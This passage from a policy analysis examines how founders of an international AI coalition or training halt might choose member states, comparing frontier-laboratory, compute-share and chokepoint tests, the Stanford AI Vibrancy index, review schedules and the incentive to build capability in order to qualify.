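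One could defend the capability reading by counting reliability as a capability. A mine or factory strengthens a supply chain only if the host government will keep exporting in a crisis, so it makes sense to prefer an aligned supplier to a larger one that might give way to Beijing. This would also explain the alarm over Kazakhstan, whose minerals are worth less to Washington if China can influence who gets them. But the argument only justifies choosing among useful suppliers by their politics, and doesn't explain why coalitions include members that supply very little.

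Political alignment therefore better explains who got in, while capability explains whom Washington tried hardest to attract. Within weeks of the launch, Ruben Durante, an economist in Singapore, predicted that the most likely new members would combine industrial relevance with a willingness to align on economic security (*Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, Ang 2025). Willingness to align has held up better than industrial relevance as a condition for membership.

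The members are fairly open about the politics, so it would be too cynical to call capability a cover story. The declaration refers to trust throughout, and *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, describes the initiative as cooperation among "like-minded countries". Political alignment does not require democracy. Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan had all signed or were about to when Estonia's foreign minister spoke of working "together with other democratic countries".

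Choosing members by political alignment has worked better than it might have for a coalition that wants to deny chips to outsiders. Four of Belfield's five suppliers have signed the original declaration, and Taiwan, the fifth, has endorsed its principles, although none of them has promised to withhold anything. This approach has worked badly for halting frontier training, because no coalition described here includes both the United States and China.

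## Combining the tests and keeping the list current

The governments behind Pax Silica and WAICO applied no published test of AI capability, so their choices don't indicate which states the three tests would select together. The table below tries the tests on 13 candidates, using one wording of each:

- **Frontier laboratory:** the state is home to a developer that has trained, from scratch, a model no more than about a year behind the world's best.
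- **Compute stock:** the state hosts at least 5 percent of the world's AI computing power.
- **Chokepoint:** the state meets all four conditions, including the power to stop a sale under its own law.

"Disputed" means that the answer depends on how drafters define a term, or on facts that outsiders can't settle.

| Candidate | Frontier laboratory | Compute stock | Chokepoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
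| United States | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| China | Pass | Pass | Disputed (heavier rare earths) |
| Taiwan | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Netherlands | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Japan | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| South Korea | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Germany | Fail | Fail | Disputed (mirrors and lasers for EUV) |
| United Kingdom | Disputed (DeepMind) | Fail | Fail |
| France | Disputed (Mistral) | Fail | Fail |
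| Saudi Arabia | Disputed (Aramco) | Fail | Fail |
| Canada | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| United Arab Emirates | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| India | Fail | Fail | Fail |

China probably passes the chokepoint test, but chipmaking uses so little of the heavier rare earths that it is hard to know how soon a cut-off would hurt production. Saudi Arabia's entry depends on a single Aramco model of unclear capability. China's two passes also depend on generous limits, and both would be disputed if the maximum lag were six months and the compute threshold were 10 percent.

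The founders could require a state to pass all three tests, any two or just one:

| Rule | Clear passes only | Disputed cases count as passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three tests | United States | United States, China |
| Two of three | United States, China | United States, China |
| Any test | United States, China, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | The same six, Germany, United Kingdom, France, Saudi Arabia |

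Only the two-of-three rule gives the same answer in both columns. It happens to select the two members of the council in MIRI's draft, but partly because it counts one advantage twice. Frontier developers need enormous numbers of chips, so a state that passes the laboratory test will often pass the compute test too. Controlling a chokepoint, even a strong one, does not by itself help a state pass another test.

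A state that passes only one of the three tests can usually frustrate an agreement, since a single developer can break a halt and a single supplier can break an embargo. That is a reason to admit states that pass any one test, as long as the founders first drop the tests their purpose doesn't need. The six states that clearly pass are the five suppliers in Belfield's chip agreement and China. A coalition that wants to deny chips to outsiders can use the chokepoint test alone, which leaves only Belfield's five unless rare earths count as a chokepoint.

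As a single candidate, the European Union would pass all three tests on a generous reading, because it has Mistral, ASML and about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power. No member state passes more than one test by itself. But the Netherlands would still have to sign any chip agreement, because it controls ASML's export licences.

### Why a share of computing power can miss a rival

A share threshold looks like a way to avoid choosing among the tests. With Epoch AI's shares by location (72 percent for the United States, 10 for China and 18 for everyone else), a treaty's starting threshold has the following effects:

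| Threshold | Groups that can reach it | Can it start without the US? | Can it start without China? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 28% | The US alone, or enough of the others | Yes | Yes |
| Above 28%, up to 72% | The US alone | No | Yes |
| Above 72%, up to 82% | The US with China, or with some of the rest | No | Yes |
| Above 82%, up to 90% | The US with China and some of the rest, or with most or all of the rest | No | Yes |
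| Above 90% | The US with China and some of the rest | No | No |

No group without the United States can pass 28 percent, because that is all the other countries have together. The United States and China together have 82 percent, but the United States and everyone except China have 90, so China is indispensable only if the threshold is above 90 percent. Even with a threshold of 80 percent, the United States could start the coalition without China by recruiting states with 8 of the remaining 18 points.

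China's position also depends on the measure. By recorded ownership it has roughly 5 percent, so it becomes indispensable only if the required share is above 95 percent. One version of the cluster data gives it 18 percent, which lowers that threshold to 82 percent.

Shares worked reasonably well for the ozone treaty because the damage from CFCs adds up, so members that used most of the gases could prevent most of the harm. Whether a halt succeeds depends instead on the size of the largest training run outside the coalition, and the members' share of the total is a poor guide to that.

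A halt that covers 90 percent of the world's computing power could still fail within a day, because a single data centre outside it can be enough to break it. Huawei's site at Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, less than half a percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If it could use all its chips for one run, at 20 percent of their rated speed, it would perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, in about nine hours, and 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks.

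The founders could instead start only when no state outside the coalition hosts more than, say, 5 percent. That would make China's membership necessary without naming China. But Horinger would still be far too large to ignore, so for a halt there is no good substitute for identifying the states that could break it. A share threshold suits an agreement on safety testing much better, because partial coverage is still useful there.

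### What a national AI index would select

Another option is to combine many measures into one score, as the ILO's founders did with railways and horsepower. The best-known example for AI is Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, describe 42 indicators for 36 countries, arranged in eight groups called pillars. Each indicator runs from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest. A weighted average of the indicators gives the score for a pillar, and a country's total is

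V = (W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + W₈p₈) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W₈),

where p is the country's score on a pillar and W is the pillar's weight. Four senior members of the team each proposed weights between 0 and 10, and the index uses the median. Research and development has a weight of 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6, and policy and governance 4. Responsible AI, education and public opinion have 2 each, and diversity has 1.

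The scores come out like this, with the 2025 figures as Ullah reports them:

| Rank | 2024 edition (data for 2023) | 2025 edition (data for 2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | United States | United States (78.60) |
| 2 | China | China (36.95) |
| 3 | United Kingdom | India (21.59) |
| 4 | India | South Korea (17.24) |
| 5 | United Arab Emirates | United Kingdom (16.64) |
| 6 | France | Singapore (16.43) |
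| 7 | South Korea | Spain (16.37) |
| 8 | Germany | United Arab Emirates (16.06) |
| 9 | Japan | Japan (16.04) |
| 10 | Singapore | Canada (15.56) |

According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026), the next update was due by the end of 2026.

The index's top two countries are the same as under the two-of-three rule, but below them the index and the three tests have little in common. India comes third and passes none of the tests. The Netherlands is in neither top ten, and Taiwan isn't among the 36 countries. The indicators include internet speed, social media posts about AI and the number of degree courses taught in English. They don't include lithography or high-bandwidth memory, and in the 2024 edition they didn't cover data centres either. This would be a serious fault in a membership rule, but it isn't one in a tool meant to describe how active a country's AI sector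 is.

In the 2025 edition, less than 1.7 points separate fourth place from tenth, so the weights largely decide the order. In the 2024 edition, the UAE had 22.72 points and France 22.54, and the pillar weights added up to 35. If a drafting committee raised the weight of policy and governance from 4 to 5, France would overtake the UAE as long as its score on that pillar was more than 35 × 0.18 = 6.3 points higher, on a scale of 100.

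Larger changes of emphasis produce different candidates. Fattorini and colleagues also calculated three narrower indices from subsets of the same data for 2023. Four states could each have claimed to be the world's third AI power that year: the United Kingdom overall, India for innovation, Luxembourg for economic competitiveness, and Belgium for policy and public engagement. They also warn that slight adjustments to the weights can significantly affect ranks outside the top few.

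The scale is also a problem because a state could lose its seat when the leader's investment grows, even if its own stays the same. American companies attracted $67.2 billion of private AI investment in 2023 and Chinese companies $7.8 billion. If the lowest country had almost none, China would score about 12 out of 100 on this indicator. If American investment then doubled and Chinese investment stayed the same, China's score would fall to about 6.

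Where a country has no figure for an indicator, the index gives it the median of all the countries. That is sensible for research, but a government that expected a figure below the median could raise its score by not publishing it. Governments could also easily raise their scores on other indicators, such as having a national AI strategy or mentioning AI in parliament.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a country's rank changed because of the country or because of the method. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025) say that *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* uses a streamlined set of indicators. AI Spectrum India reports that India climbed from seventh place to third, although the previous edition ranked it fourth. Recalculated scores for the earlier year might explain the difference. *AGILE Index 2025* (2025), which instead rates AI governance in 40 countries, reports that the top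 two, the United States and China, have swapped places since its previous edition.

### How quickly each part of the table goes out of date

Positions change fastest in the laboratory column, where a single release can change a country's lag by months, so the one-year limit in the table is deliberately loose.

The coalition needs to review computing power more often than most treaties allow. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, total capacity grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year from 2022. Sales have grown more slowly since 2024, by a factor of about 2.5 a year on Epoch AI's figures. If the total stock grows at that slower rate for three years after the founders draw up their list, it will be almost 16 times as large, and about 94 percent of it will be chips made after the list was drawn up.

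The ranking of states may change much less than their stock of chips. Europe 2031 forecasts that by 2031 the United States will have a little under 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, China about 15 percent and Europe about 5, measured in gigawatts. It also expects growth in gigawatts to slow from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times in 2031. At the slower rate, roughly half of the stock in any year would already have existed three years earlier. So the founders could start with yearly checks and make them less frequent later.

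Chokepoints usually erode unevenly and over years. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, largely because official Nvidia exports to China had paused. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, so its lead in China does not mean the chokepoint has ended. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China was 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain. Since South Korea's chokepoint is weakening faster than the Dutch one, the two countries need not keep their places on the list for the same length of time.

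### A fixed list, a regular review or a formula

Suppose South Korea trains a model in 2027 that is six months behind the world's best. Under a fixed list, its status stays the same until the founders amend the treaty. That is tolerable if South Korea is already a member with full duties. Otherwise, a frontier developer remains outside the coalition, which may need every founder's consent to change that.

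A review every three years, starting in 2029, would let members correct the list, but only after Korean developers had spent two years at the frontier. The review would also need evidence from someone other than the candidates. Liu and Turobov divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and compare countries' positions with their official AI policies. They find that governments tend to name visible end products, such as language models, and miss the materials, packaging and networking equipment that make those products possible. If each government nominated its own strengths, governments would probably leave out some important chokepoints.

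An automatic formula would admit South Korea at the next yearly calculation, without a vote, and remove it if its best model fell 13 months behind in 2028. Repeated entry and exit would be a nuisance for a council and worse for inspectors, who might lose access to a laboratory just because of one bad year. The founders can reduce this problem by setting a lower bar for staying than for joining. For example, a state might join at 5 percent of the world's computing power and lose its seat only after three years below 3 percent. Averaging over several years also helps. Fattorini and colleagues planned to add three- or five-year averages to the Stanford tool because single years can be unrepresentative. But averages are slow to reflect rapid growth. A state whose share rose from 1 percent to 4 and then to 10 would have a three-year average of only 5.

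A less obvious weakness of formulas is that their unit of measurement can go out of date even when the calculation is correct. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while arithmetic speed alone had grown 2.6 times. The capacity to run agents also depends on memory and the links between chips. A treaty that measured only arithmetic speed would have missed much of the change in what the chips could do.

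The best arrangement is probably a mixture in which the founders name the states without which the agreement can't work, recalculate the other candidates' scores every year, and let the results trigger a review instead of deciding membership by themselves. A state should keep its duties as long as it has anything to inspect, even if it loses its seat.

### The incentive to qualify

If a capability test gives a state a vote for building a frontier model or a huge data centre, it rewards the activity that the agreement may exist to restrain.

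How much this matters depends on how close a state already is to building. Let B be the benefit that a government expects from a project apart from any seat, C the cost, and V the value of the seat. The government would build without the treaty if B is greater than C. The promise of a seat changes its decision only when

B < C < B + V.

The problem is greatest for governments near the membership threshold and for tests that are cheap to pass. It does not arise for the United States and China, which would build anyway, or for states where the cost of building is far too high.

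A fixed compute threshold can be very cheap to meet. If chips run at 20 percent of their rated speed, as in the Horinger example, and a government can rent an H100 for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million. Staff and failed attempts could multiply the bill several times, but it would still be small for a government that badly wanted a place on the council. The resulting model might be poor but would still count, whereas a test of capability would be harder to pass just by spending money.

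South Korea is the obvious borderline case. It already passes the chokepoint test, so under a two-of-three rule a single frontier model would earn it a seat. Its government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Interviewed in *스탠퍼드 AI인덱스 총괄 "한국, AI 3강 가려면 특화모델 더 내놔야"* (김, 2026), the head of Stanford's AI Index advised Seoul to develop specialised models for particular industries rather than compete with the United States and China on giant general-purpose ones. A two-of-three rule would push Seoul towards the general-purpose models. But Seoul already has commercial and strategic reasons for its ambition, so its case is weak evidence that a treaty seat would make much difference.

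But if membership brings inspections and limits with little influence, a state near the membership threshold has a reason to stay below it or hide its AI capabilities.

One way to avoid rewarding states for building AI capability is to count only what they had on a past date, as the NPT did with nuclear explosions, so that nothing they build afterwards can earn them a seat. This works well as long as governments believe the date will never move, but keeping the list current means moving it. If a government thinks there is an even chance that the next review will count new laboratories, it still has roughly half the incentive to build them, reduced somewhat by the wait. The founders can't promise both to update the list as capabilities change and never to reward states for building more.

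The founders could avoid part of this problem by separating votes from duties. Votes would depend on a state's position at the cut-off date, while duties would apply to any party that later crossed the threshold. A state that built a frontier laboratory after that date would then face inspections but would not gain a council seat. Late developers, however, would see this as a permanent privilege for the states that built first. India has refused to join the NPT for more than half a century because of a similar bargain, and a state that stayed out of an AI agreement for the same reason would have no vote and no duties under it.

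A chokepoint test weakens the reward in another way, because a state can't qualify quickly. No government would take on anything like ASML's two decades of work on EUV lithography just for a council seat. Even if a second country learned to make EUV machines in large numbers, buyers could then switch between the two suppliers, and both countries might fail the test.

But the test gives the present holders a reason to keep production scarce. If a seat depended on the chokepoint, each advanced factory that TSMC opens in Arizona would slightly weaken Taiwan's claim, giving Taipei one more reason to resist moving production abroad. A supply chain with few factories would suit a coalition that wants to monitor chips, but not one that wants its members to have secure supplies.

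The incentive to build models to pass a capability test matters most for a halt, because the states that respond to it would be building what the members want to stop. It matters much less for common testing standards, which don't limit how many models a state may train. For a halt, the danger is greatest before the agreement takes effect, while governments are discussing the test and nobody is enforcing a limit. A cut-off date announced at the end of the negotiations would come too late to prevent a rush, so governments that propose a capability test should propose one that has already passed at the same time.
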